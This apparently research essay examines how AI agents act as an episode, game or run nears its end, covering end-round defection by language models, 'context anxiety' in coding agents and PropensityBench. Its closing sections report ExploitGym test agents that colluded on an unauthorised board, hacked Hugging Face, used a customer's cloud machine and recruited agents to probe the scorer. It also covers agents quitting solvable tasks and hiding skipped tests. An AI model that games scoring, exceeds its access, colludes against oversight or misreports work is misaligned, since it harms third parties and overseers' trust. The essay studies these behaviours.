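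A single agent learned to harvest apples sustainably, but groups did so only after a long period of overharvesting. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and the apples remained plentiful. Then the agents became good at collecting and stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500, they increasingly used a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents collecting at any moment, the apples recovered. In a version without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

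This depletion happened with hundreds of steps still to go, so it wasn't a response to the episode ending. Agents working alone avoided it, which points to competition as the cause. The agents saw only the part of the map around them and no clock, so they would have had trouble timing an attempt to take more just before the end.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. Much like Olson's stationary bandit, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. The other agents stripped most of the remaining map.

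Later studies mostly change other features of the problem. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a similar apple game, also with 1,000-step episodes, in which agents can permanently destroy separate patches. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to divide the resource and examines which allocation rules sustain cooperation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), a single agent managing a fishery came close to the best possible result and stopped fishing when stocks were low.

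Some studies consider short-sighted harvesters, but they don't test whether a short horizon makes a trained agent take more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a fishing agent that considers only the current period's profit and takes 50% more than the largest sustainable catch. The agent follows a rule the researchers wrote, not one it learned. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) shows that harvesting at maximum effort is the equilibrium for myopic agents, and that this exhausts the stock only if the stock is small enough, given the number of agents and the stock's growth rate. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) notes that the best harvesting policy in its model depends on the discount factor, but it varies how accurately the agent perceives the stock rather than the discount factor.

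*Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* contains the simulation closest to the theory. It models people who share a resource for a known length of time. When the simulated users gave no weight to the future, they quickly exhausted the resource. When they gave the future more weight, they cooperated for longer, but cooperation still declined towards the end of every simulation, and the resource eventually collapsed. The users are designed to take the remaining time into account, so the simulation doesn't show whether a trained agent would discover the same behaviour.

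In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied the discount factor of trained agents. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can use a beam to remove each other for a while. Agents that gave more weight to the future attacked more often. Leibo and colleagues think this is because an attack brings no immediate reward and helps only later, when the attacker can collect apples without competition. When apples were very plentiful, agents didn't learn to attack at any discount factor tested.

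This result supports the no-stake thesis, because removing a rival is a way of building up control, and the more short-sighted agents invested less in gaining control. It doesn't test the extraction thesis, because apples in this game reappear after a fixed delay however many the agents take. Perolat and colleagues' game has a stock that can run out, and an appendix to their paper plots results for groups that mix agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. But they draw no conclusion from the comparison, and every episode has the same length.

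Language models have also played shared-resource games. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that extraction jumped in the final period, though taking more did not harm the other players. *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out that exhausting the stock at the end of a 120-round game is optimal.

No published experiment seems to vary the episode length for agents trained by reinforcement learning, or whether they can see a clock, and then measure how much of a depletable stock they leave behind. Researchers could test this by modestly changing Perolat and colleagues' game. They could put a single agent on each map, to rule out competition, and train it with episodes of 200, 1,000 or 5,000 steps, with and without a clock and with and without bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with a clock and no bootstrapping would learn to strip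 the map of apples in the last steps of an episode. For this to count as extraction, the apples would also have to carry over from one episode to the next.

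## Do language models exploit a partner when they know the game is ending?

A language model can read in its instructions that a game has ten rounds, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning has to discover over many episodes that its last step is different. The language model's training text probably also included discussions of how people play such games. Researchers have mostly studied what models do with this knowledge in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

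In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition gives a player a reason to cooperate, because the other may respond to a defection by no longer cooperating in later rounds.

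That reason disappears in the last round. Both players should defect in round 10, since nothing follows it. Their moves in round 9 then can't affect round 10, so they should defect there too, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. They finish with 10 points each instead of 30. In the harvesting model, backward induction led a lone agent to preserve its stock until the last step, because that agent later collected whatever it left. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player benefits from restraint only if the other player reciprocates.

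The argument assumes that both players reason from the last round to the first and expect each other to do so. Suppose one of them instead plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

| Plan over ten rounds | Own score | Score of the tit-for-tat partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 27 |
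| Cooperate eight times, then defect twice | 30 | 25 |
| Always defect | 14 | 9 |

The best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Defecting then gains the player 2 points and leaves the partner with 3 fewer, so it is a small case of extraction. A player who follows backward induction and defects from the start gets less than half as much as one who follows the best plan.

People cooperate more than backward induction predicts, but they cooperate less as the end approaches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites experiments in which cooperation is usually 10 to 20% in the last round.

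### Three ways to play a known last round

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts stated the number of rounds, listed every earlier move, and labelled the choices with neutral letters. The table shows the share of cooperative moves, averaged over the study's ten-round cooperation games, which include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
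|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Its play resembles the best plan against tit-for-tat. The explanations that Gemini 3 models gave for their moves changed at the same point. Affonso found that they often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, and then talked more about strategy and defecting. He compares this to a 1982 economic model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same thing, so the pattern isn't limited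 to Google's models.

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. It therefore had no end effect, because it had no cooperation left to withdraw.

The choice of opponents probably explains Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in round 10. The larger models in the study played only against scripts, including one that always defects. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10 if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before. So it may well have cooperated with nearly every partner that was still cooperating and defected mostly against those that weren't.

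Affonso suggests that models like this value cooperation for its own sake, perhaps because of how Anthropic trains them. He also allows that they may not apply backward induction. Both explanations fit the moves, so a researcher could test them by asking the same model which final move scores highest, without having it play. A model that answers correctly and still cooperates in the game would be giving up points knowingly.

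His summary that Anthropic's frontier models keep cooperating to the end is too broad, because Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate nearly halved in the last round. The larger models also played each script only once per game, so small differences are meaningless. For example, the rise in Opus 4.6's rate between rounds 9 and 10 comes from a single game out of 72.

### When the ending is only probable

A game can also end at random. Players then have no known last round to exploit, but the chance of ending still affects how much later rounds are worth. Suppose a partner cooperates until someone defects against it and then defects for good. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average and defecting throughout is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is worth more when δ is above one half.

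*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) told models the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% in separate tournaments, and asked them to maximise their total score. The values in the two middle columns below come from the formulas and ignore the tournament's limit of 30 rounds per match.

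| Chance of ending after each round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed when the formulas favoured defecting. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 87% to 96%, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model as becoming even more cooperative as the future shrank. The rise is probably an effect of short matches. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves, and GPT-4o-mini opened by cooperating. It defected only after a partner had done so, and partners had little time to defect first. Unlike Gemini, GPT-4o-mini failed to adapt its opening move, but the rise doesn't show that it became more generous.

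The tournaments started with two copies each of twelve kinds of player, ten of which were scripts. After each phase, the kinds with better scores got more copies. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o-mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini scored only slightly higher, at 2.21 points per move to GPT-4o-mini's 2.17, but the selection rule was designed to magnify small differences.

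Both developers' models often mentioned the time horizon when explaining their moves, but they made different choices when they did. Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled explanations from all seven of their tournaments, two of which used the older Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the chance of ending was 25%, the Gemini models cooperated in 62.5% of moves where they mentioned the horizon and 81.6% where they didn't. Across all the tournaments, OpenAI's models cooperated more when they mentioned the horizon (91.0% against 83.7%). One of GPT-4o-mini's explanations noted the 75% chance of ending and then recommended cooperating to build trust, which doesn't follow from the game being likely to end.

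Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with small models that were modest even for 2025. Their results show that a shorter expected future can make one model far more selfish, but they didn't test how a model plays when it knows in advance which round is the last.

### Models that ignore the last round

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found models that responded to the kind of ending but not to the ending itself. In the study's public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Contributing nothing is the most profitable choice in a single round.

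Teo tested six openly available Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. At every size, average contributions rose slightly over the ten rounds, while people in the comparison group gave about 0.9 tokens less with each round.

Teo then compared a game of known length with one that had a stated chance of continuing. The largest model trained to follow instructions gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, while smaller models gave about the same in both. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the large model still contributed its usual amount, with one exception that Teo treats as noise.

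Teo explains this with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps they reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. On this account, a model sets its level of play by the type of game it recognises and keeps that level in every round. It has learned that people cooperate more in open-ended games, but it doesn't apply the implications of this to round 10.

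This reading of the choices is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine the models' internals. The paper is also a working draft and covers one family of models.

### Scale, training or prompts?

Teo suggests that scale explains the difference from Affonso's results, because Affonso's frontier models are larger than any in the Qwen experiment. A small model may not be able to apply the reasoning that leads to defecting in the last round. But scale can't be the whole explanation. In Affonso's results, DeepSeek R1 cooperated at a flat rate throughout, even though it is much larger than any of Teo's models and was trained to reason step by step. Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation sharply in the last round, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, didn't. These results suggest that a model able to see the opportunity to defect won't always take it.

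Training better explains the differences between models that can presumably all do the calculation. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did. Cooperation also changed quickly between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time across the cooperation games, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, and the larger GPT-5.4 48.4%. A company that had tested one version for fair dealing therefore couldn't assume that the next would behave the same way. These results don't show which part of the training is responsible, since the developers differ in many ways at once. Training for reasoning is one possible cause, as Teo cites two studies from 2025 that found models trained this way contribute less in public goods games.

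The prompt can also change the horizon on which a model acts. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two firms in a market game. Each firm chose how much to produce, and higher total output made production less profitable for both. If each firm pursued only its own profit, each would produce 5 units and earn 25, but if both limited production to 3.75 units, each would earn about 28.

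When the prompt told agents in these experiments to maximise their return for the current round only, they played selfishly. When it described a repeated game, two agents that began by producing 5 units each had both cut production to 3.75 by round 5. In round 9, one of them raised its production to 4.5. In the last round, an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to a rival producing 4.5. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play became unstable and depended heavily on the model.

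Yao and colleagues describe the agents' concern for each other as fading steadily as the rounds run out, and they base a formula on this, but their estimates look more like a late drop. The weight an agent put on its rival's profit was 1 in round 5, 0.6 in round 9 and 0 at the end, while the formula would put it below 1 in round 5. The runs are illustrations, and there are too few to establish the shape of the decline. Some of the prompts also described the benefits of cooperating and included instructions to punish a rival that didn't, so part of the cooperation was instructed.

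GPT-4o-mini's cooperation varied a lot with the set-up. It cooperated about 87% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer matches, but only 50% of the time in Affonso's games, where its cooperation declined gradually over the ten rounds. The two studies used different prompts, games and opponents, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. But the gap makes it risky to treat any of these percentages as a fixed trait of a model.

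A model probably needs a certain level of ability to time a defection, while training and prompts influence whether it does so. The evidence doesn't support singling out one of these as the cause. Running Teo's prompts on Affonso's models would be an easy way to check.

### A hidden end is a different game

An agent can exploit a last round only if it knows which round is last. Researchers can easily overlook this because they know the length of the game even when the players don't. Pardo and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robots, which learned to lunge at the end only when they could observe how much time was left.

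Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) made and later corrected this mistake in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, a study of seven models. Every game of their repeated prisoner's dilemma lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the current round number and nothing about the total. The first version of the study, from March 2026, compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for a game of known length, which is that both players always defect. By that standard, the models' steady cooperation looked like a departure from rational play.

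The corrected version withdraws the comparison. A player who doesn't know when the game will end has little reason to treat round 15 differently from round 5. Under the scoring used here, cooperating can be the better choice if the player thinks another round is more likely than not and the partner reciprocates. The models may have cooperated out of generosity, or to protect points they wrongly expected to earn in later rounds. That mistake can't explain the same pattern of moves in Affonso's games, because his players knew that round 10 was the last.

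A second error in the study caused most of an apparent decline in cooperation that could have been mistaken for an end effect. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens (the units of text that models process) on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. As first recorded, cooperation fell to about 76% over the course of the game. Counting only the moves that models actually made, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five.

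The audit also shows that wording alone can change how a model treats its opponent. In a separate bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini bluffed about 8% of the time under the original description and 65 to 67% under two plainer ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at nearly the same rate under all three.

### Games with a stock to share

GovSim (2024), a simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether language models use up a shared resource, something the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they can talk to each other and decide how much to catch, and the fish they leave double before the next month, up to the limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can catch 10 tonnes every month without depleting it. Most of the models tested emptied the lake, often early in a run that could have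 lasted twelve months.

When the lake collapses early in a run, the approaching end isn't the cause. The collapse resembles the result Perolat and colleagues got when they put learning agents on a map with apples to harvest, and competition emptied the map long before the episode finished. GovSim's standard runs all have the same maximum length, so comparing them can't show how a nearer end would change the agents' behavior. The incentive would be strong if agents knew which month was the last. Five agents with a full lake could then take 20 tonnes each instead of 10 and lose nothing by emptying it.

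Affonso's set includes a commons dilemma, but it isn't suited to the question either. Players take from 100 units, and each scores what it took unless the total exceeds 70, in which case everyone gets zero. The penalty for taking too much comes in the same round, so players can't escape it by waiting until the last round. In the rules as described, units left behind don't add to anyone's later harvest, so holding back wastes them without helping the other players.

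Downes and colleagues found that extraction jumped in the final period, but this left the other players no worse off, so it doesn't settle the question either. Teo varied what players knew about the ending, but in a game where contributions to the pot don't build up from one round to the next. So it remains unclear whether a language model would deplete a shared stock *because* its end was near.

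Researchers could adapt GovSim to test this. They could tell some agents that month 12 is the last, tell others that any month might be the last, and tell the rest nothing about the end. They could also tell half the agents that another group will take over the lake. If nobody will use the lake afterwards, emptying it in month 12 is just sensible use of the fish. An agent that empties it just as readily when it knows another group will take over is extracting resources at that group's expense. A version with one agent per lake would show how much of the depletion comes from the ending and how much from competition between agents.

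### How far a few points can stand for resources

These games help isolate the effect of a known ending because rounds 9 and 10 have the same rules and scoring, and usually much the same history. When Gemini 3 Pro goes from cooperating in half its games to cooperating in none, the approaching end is the obvious explanation, since the game has no unfinished work to rush through.

However, the stakes are only points in a prompt. Nobody loses anything when a script gets 0 instead of 3, and a model may treat defecting as a legitimate move, like a bluff in poker. The prisoner's dilemma is also widely discussed in social science, so a model may recognise it even when the choices are labelled with neutral letters, and give the textbook answer. Affonso planned versions with cover stories and different goals but didn't run them at scale. A more convincing test would describe a supplier or colleague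 who bears a stated loss, and would avoid the standard prisoner's dilemma scores.

The games also provide almost no evidence about the no-stake thesis. Players can't collect passwords or slowly build control. They can only earn a partner's goodwill in early rounds and exploit it in the last. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern shows that a model may invest in something when the whole benefit comes within the game. None of these games tests whether it would leave alone an asset that became useful in round 11, after the game has ended.

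The relationship ends in round 10, but the agent may continue. Defecting becomes safe because the partner can no longer respond, though a record that later partners could read would make it somewhat riskier. An agent can face this situation many times within one long run, whenever it deals with a customer or another agent for the last time. An agent nearing the end of its own run, with little time or context window left, may still be dealing with people who can respond.

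## What do language-model agents do when their own run is running out?

A coding agent on a long job can run short of room in its context window or use up most of the computing budget its operator set. Some language models have stopped work while they still had plenty left. This is nearly the opposite of the harvesting model, in which an agent near its limit takes everything that still earns reward.

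### Running short of context

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) gives an early account of how an agent behaves as its context window fills, based on moving the company's coding agent, Devin, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. When it estimated that it was nearly out of room, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even if the estimate was wrong. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

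Cognition's engineers switched on a window of a million tokens but let the model use only 200,000, which raised the model's estimate of its remaining room without giving it more. The model then behaved normally. They had earlier put reminders in the prompt, but this was clumsier because the reminders had to appear at both the beginning and the end. Cognition gives no measurements, so it's unclear how often the shortcuts occurred or how much the larger window helped.

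The model also became more cautious as it neared the limit of its context window. Early in a session it ran many commands at once, which fills the window quickly. No other agent can use the room left in a context window, so this caution can't have saved anything for a successor. The model may just have been protecting its work, since an agent that runs out of room in the middle of an edit can lose what it has done.

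The model's notes are harder to explain by their benefit within the run, because such notes are mostly useful after the context is gone. Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries to files without being told to, and did so more as its context window filled. Sometimes it spent more tokens on the summaries than on the problem. Cognition infers that training taught the model to store information this way. If so, training probably rewarded the model over a period longer than one context window, so the end of a window didn't end the episode. The notes left out important details, though, and Devin did worse when it relied on them alone.

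### How often do models give up too early?

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety in six reasoning models. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the study's 270 puzzles ranged from 7 moves to 4,095. A panel of language models then checked each solver's reasoning for claims that the task was too long to complete. The researchers attributed a failure to anxiety if the model abandoned the puzzle with such a claim, and to a lack of ability if it tried and got the answer wrong.

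| Model | Share of its failures due to anxiety, by this measure |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost all of the hardest puzzles. Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition had complained about, rarely did. A single puzzle may not trigger the behaviour that a coding session of several hours does, or the two accounts may use the same name for different behaviours.

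After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that answers with signs of anxiety were correct 15.3 percentage points less often. When such answers were correct, they were 54% longer. The researchers attribute this to anxious models overestimating how much text a task needs. After each model answered, they asked it how many tokens the solution had required. Estimates from models that had shown anxiety were 24% too high, while estimates from the others were 19% too low.

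That question came after the puzzle, which weakens the explanation. A model that struggles may complain about its limits, write at length, get the answer wrong and then guess high, without the guess having caused the rest. Some of the complaints may also have been reasonable. The researchers describe every puzzle as well within the models' limits, which they put at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. But if each move takes about ten tokens to write down, the longest solution needs about 41,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning.

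Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. They fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning showed no signs of anxiety. On seven-disk puzzles, which were not in its training examples, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34. But the model solved only two of the 30 puzzles (6.7%), up from one (3.3%). It persisted for up to 38,000 tokens and usually still failed, so on most of these puzzles the original model had lost little by giving up and had saved some computing power. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a gain of two puzzles, while a model trained on all the correct solutions, including the anxious ones, dropped to 46.7%.

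The study compares puzzles of different lengths. To test whether an approaching end changes behaviour, researchers would have to give a model the same puzzle with different amounts of room left.

### When does hurrying become extraction?

A hurried agent does less work or does it worse, but it is extracting only if it gains by leaving someone else with a loss. Suppose a coding agent near the end of its run skips the tests. If it tells the user, the user knows what work remains. But if it reports the job as finished and gets full credit, it has raised its score by leaving the user with undetected bugs, which is a form of extraction.

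The models in the Hanoi study wrote that the task was too long for them, which is how the judges detected the anxiety. They earned nothing by stopping, so they weren't extracting resources. It's less clear whether the shortcuts Cognition reported were extraction, because Cognition doesn't say whether the model admitted to taking them.

To find out whether an agent skips tests because it is short of room or because it has an incentive to, an experimenter could keep the remaining room constant and vary whether the grader can tell that tests were skipped. An agent that responds to the incentive should skip more tests when the grader can't tell, while one that is only short of room should skip about as many either way.

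### Deadlines and harmful shortcuts

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent will take a shortcut that endangers other people, which is closer to extraction. The agent gets a task and two tools for completing it. One tool is safe. The other is harmful, and the instructions forbid its use and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent can't fix, so the agent has to either fail the task or break the rule. Meanwhile, it receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages pressing it to finish.

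The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (AI systems copying or spreading themselves). Each scenario comes with six kinds of pressure, including time, financial stakes, scarce resources and threats to the agent's own survival. Sehwag and colleagues report that all six made agents choose the harmful tool more often. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the models they highlight, at 79.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

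Time pressure can therefore make a model more willing to harm others, as well as more hurried. But the deadline in these scenarios applies to the task, and the agent continues to exist after it passes, so the result doesn't show how an agent behaves when it is about to end. Repetition may also explain part of the increase. A run stops as soon as the agent uses the harmful tool, so the share of agents that have used it can only grow as the messages accumulate. Sending twelve neutral reminders instead would show how much of the growth comes from having more chances to use the tool.

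Thirty-five of the benchmark's scenarios are about acquiring and managing resources, and each has a version with time pressure. These scenarios could test how an agent behaves when its own run is about to end if the messages were about the run stopping instead of the job being due.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

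OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a program by using one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, though the test designers hadn't intended that. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

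The agents seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the tests were scored. Many had concluded that their own task was impossible but still wanted a pass, and they hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Many had several motives, and the scorer was the main one for about 60%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

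The agents also wrongly believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the required data by a forbidden route. They had already worked out that data, and according to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted it and passed. Because agents respond to the scoring they expect, this mistake gave them a reason to look for resources they didn't need.

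### Why agents with bounded runs looked outside

An agent didn't have to care about anything beyond its own run to join this attack. Many of these runs lasted for days, and information about the scorer could have turned a fail into a pass within hours, so the no-stake thesis doesn't predict restraint here. These agents also had almost nothing to gain from honest work. As in the earlier example about seizing the reward process, the incentive is strongest for an agent that is failing at its task.

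In one episode that fits this reading well, a leading coordinator on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the tests. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

Other evidence fits less well. The AI classifier labeled 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. METR reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something useful and pass it on.

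Agents joined the intrusion because others had found a way in, and they joined at every stage of their runs, not just near the end. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part. With participation that high, agents near the end of their runs can't have joined much more often than the rest.

The incident also provides little evidence about the last step itself. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. The team also didn't study in detail what agents did when a dwindling budget forced them to submit.

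The agents did harm others, mainly Hugging Face. They also ran their own code on a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented for other work. This diverted computing power, but the agents mainly wanted the machine for its internet connection, and METR doesn't describe them as short of processing capacity. On 4 July, a few days before the attack, heavy use by agents had caused an outage in a software store inside OpenAI. Such an outage harms everyone who shares the service, whether or not any agent's run is about to end.

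### Little budget and little to lose

The remaining budget mattered more when the group wanted to run what METR calls "self-risking experiments", which could wreck the task of whichever agent tried them. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, and they looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part.

Some of the persuasion was forceful. After one agent promised to run a trial and then tried to put it off for two hours, another agent told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. In a separate trial, an agent had to disable the program it was supposed to break into, leaving it with nothing to attack if the idea failed. It got permission only on condition that it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that can't be undone. METR quotes the word from that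 one message, and the group doesn't seem to have used it as a general name for such trials.

| Agent | Budget left | How it saw its own chances | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer for a test that might crash its run | Small | Not stated | Ran the test, and its record ends straight afterwards |
| Agent that received the "permadeath" message | Probably small | Thought it was already disqualified | Decided to run the test |
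| Agent that tried to delay | Undisclosed | Accepted that an earlier mistake had lowered them | Appears to have gone ahead |
| Recruit for an ambitious test of the scorer | Very large | Thought they might be close to zero | Agreed, with an unknown result |
| Agent that first proposed testing the scorer this way | Nearly gone | Thought the answer it already had was probably right | Removed its own test minutes before submitting |

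A small budget alone doesn't explain these choices. The recruit with a very large budget agreed to end its run early because it thought the run might already be worth almost nothing to it: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had invented the method backed out, even though it had almost no budget left, because it estimated that its test would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing its task.

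An agent stands to lose the score it can still expect, which depends on its chance of passing as well as the time it has left. An agent with an hour left and a good answer has far more to lose than one with four days left and an impossible task. The second agent has almost nothing to lose, much like the assistant whose losses stop at its budget. Recruiters who looked only for small budgets were using a rough guide to how much an agent had to lose. When they argued with a reluctant agent, they pointed out that it was already disqualified.

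Agents near the end of their runs were also useful to the group for an innocent reason. One kind of trial was meant to reveal what happened during scoring, which takes place only after an agent submits, so an agent that was about to submit anyway had less to lose by taking part. When the idea for these trials first appeared, several agents nearing the end of their budgets tried it without waiting for a recruiter.

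OpenAI had individual budget sizes removed from the published report, so outsiders can't check how closely an agent's willingness to take risks followed the budget it had left. Even with those figures, the recruiters' choice of whom to approach would distort the comparison. If they mostly approached agents with small budgets, most volunteers would have small budgets even if every agent were equally willing.

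### Acting for the other agents

An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to volunteer for a trial that can't improve that score, even if it has nothing to lose, and these trials also took effort. Several agents wrote that the result would come too late for them and that they were helping their peers. One arranged for information to reach the board after its run ended, and noted that it would never see the result.

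This doesn't fit a goal that stops at the end of the run. An agent that sought reward only within its own run would want something in return for helping agents in other runs, but METR found only a few explicit trades. METR also didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work, although agents did prefer work that would help with their own task.

Volunteering makes more sense if an agent values the other agents' scores as well as its own. Suppose a trial is certain to end the volunteer's run but has a 10% chance of working, and success would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents. On average, the trial adds 0.3 passes among those agents. An agent that gives every pass the same weight should therefore volunteer whenever its own chance of passing is below 30%. Most of these agents were copies of one model, so volunteering could reflect the concern for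 all copies that defines a beyond-episode reward seeker.

The agents may also have been following orders. Coordinators gave assignments to agents on the board, and one agent wrote that it should obey the collective. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases, which might explain much of this behavior, but the team didn't investigate it. An agent that obeys whoever gives it instructions would also have volunteered for a trial that helped nobody, while an agent that cares about its copies would have refused.

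We can't tell from the quoted reasoning which explanation is right. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its choices, and METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worries that the anecdotes Sol picked are too flattering. At least one agent, the inventor of the scorer test, put its own task first when it had to decide. The agents ran on nearly identical models, so they probably acted differently because they were in different positions and had read different messages.

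### Work that outlasted the agents

The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the second agent could take over the research. The second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Neither agent had to run long enough to complete the whole project, because the notes persisted outside both of them.

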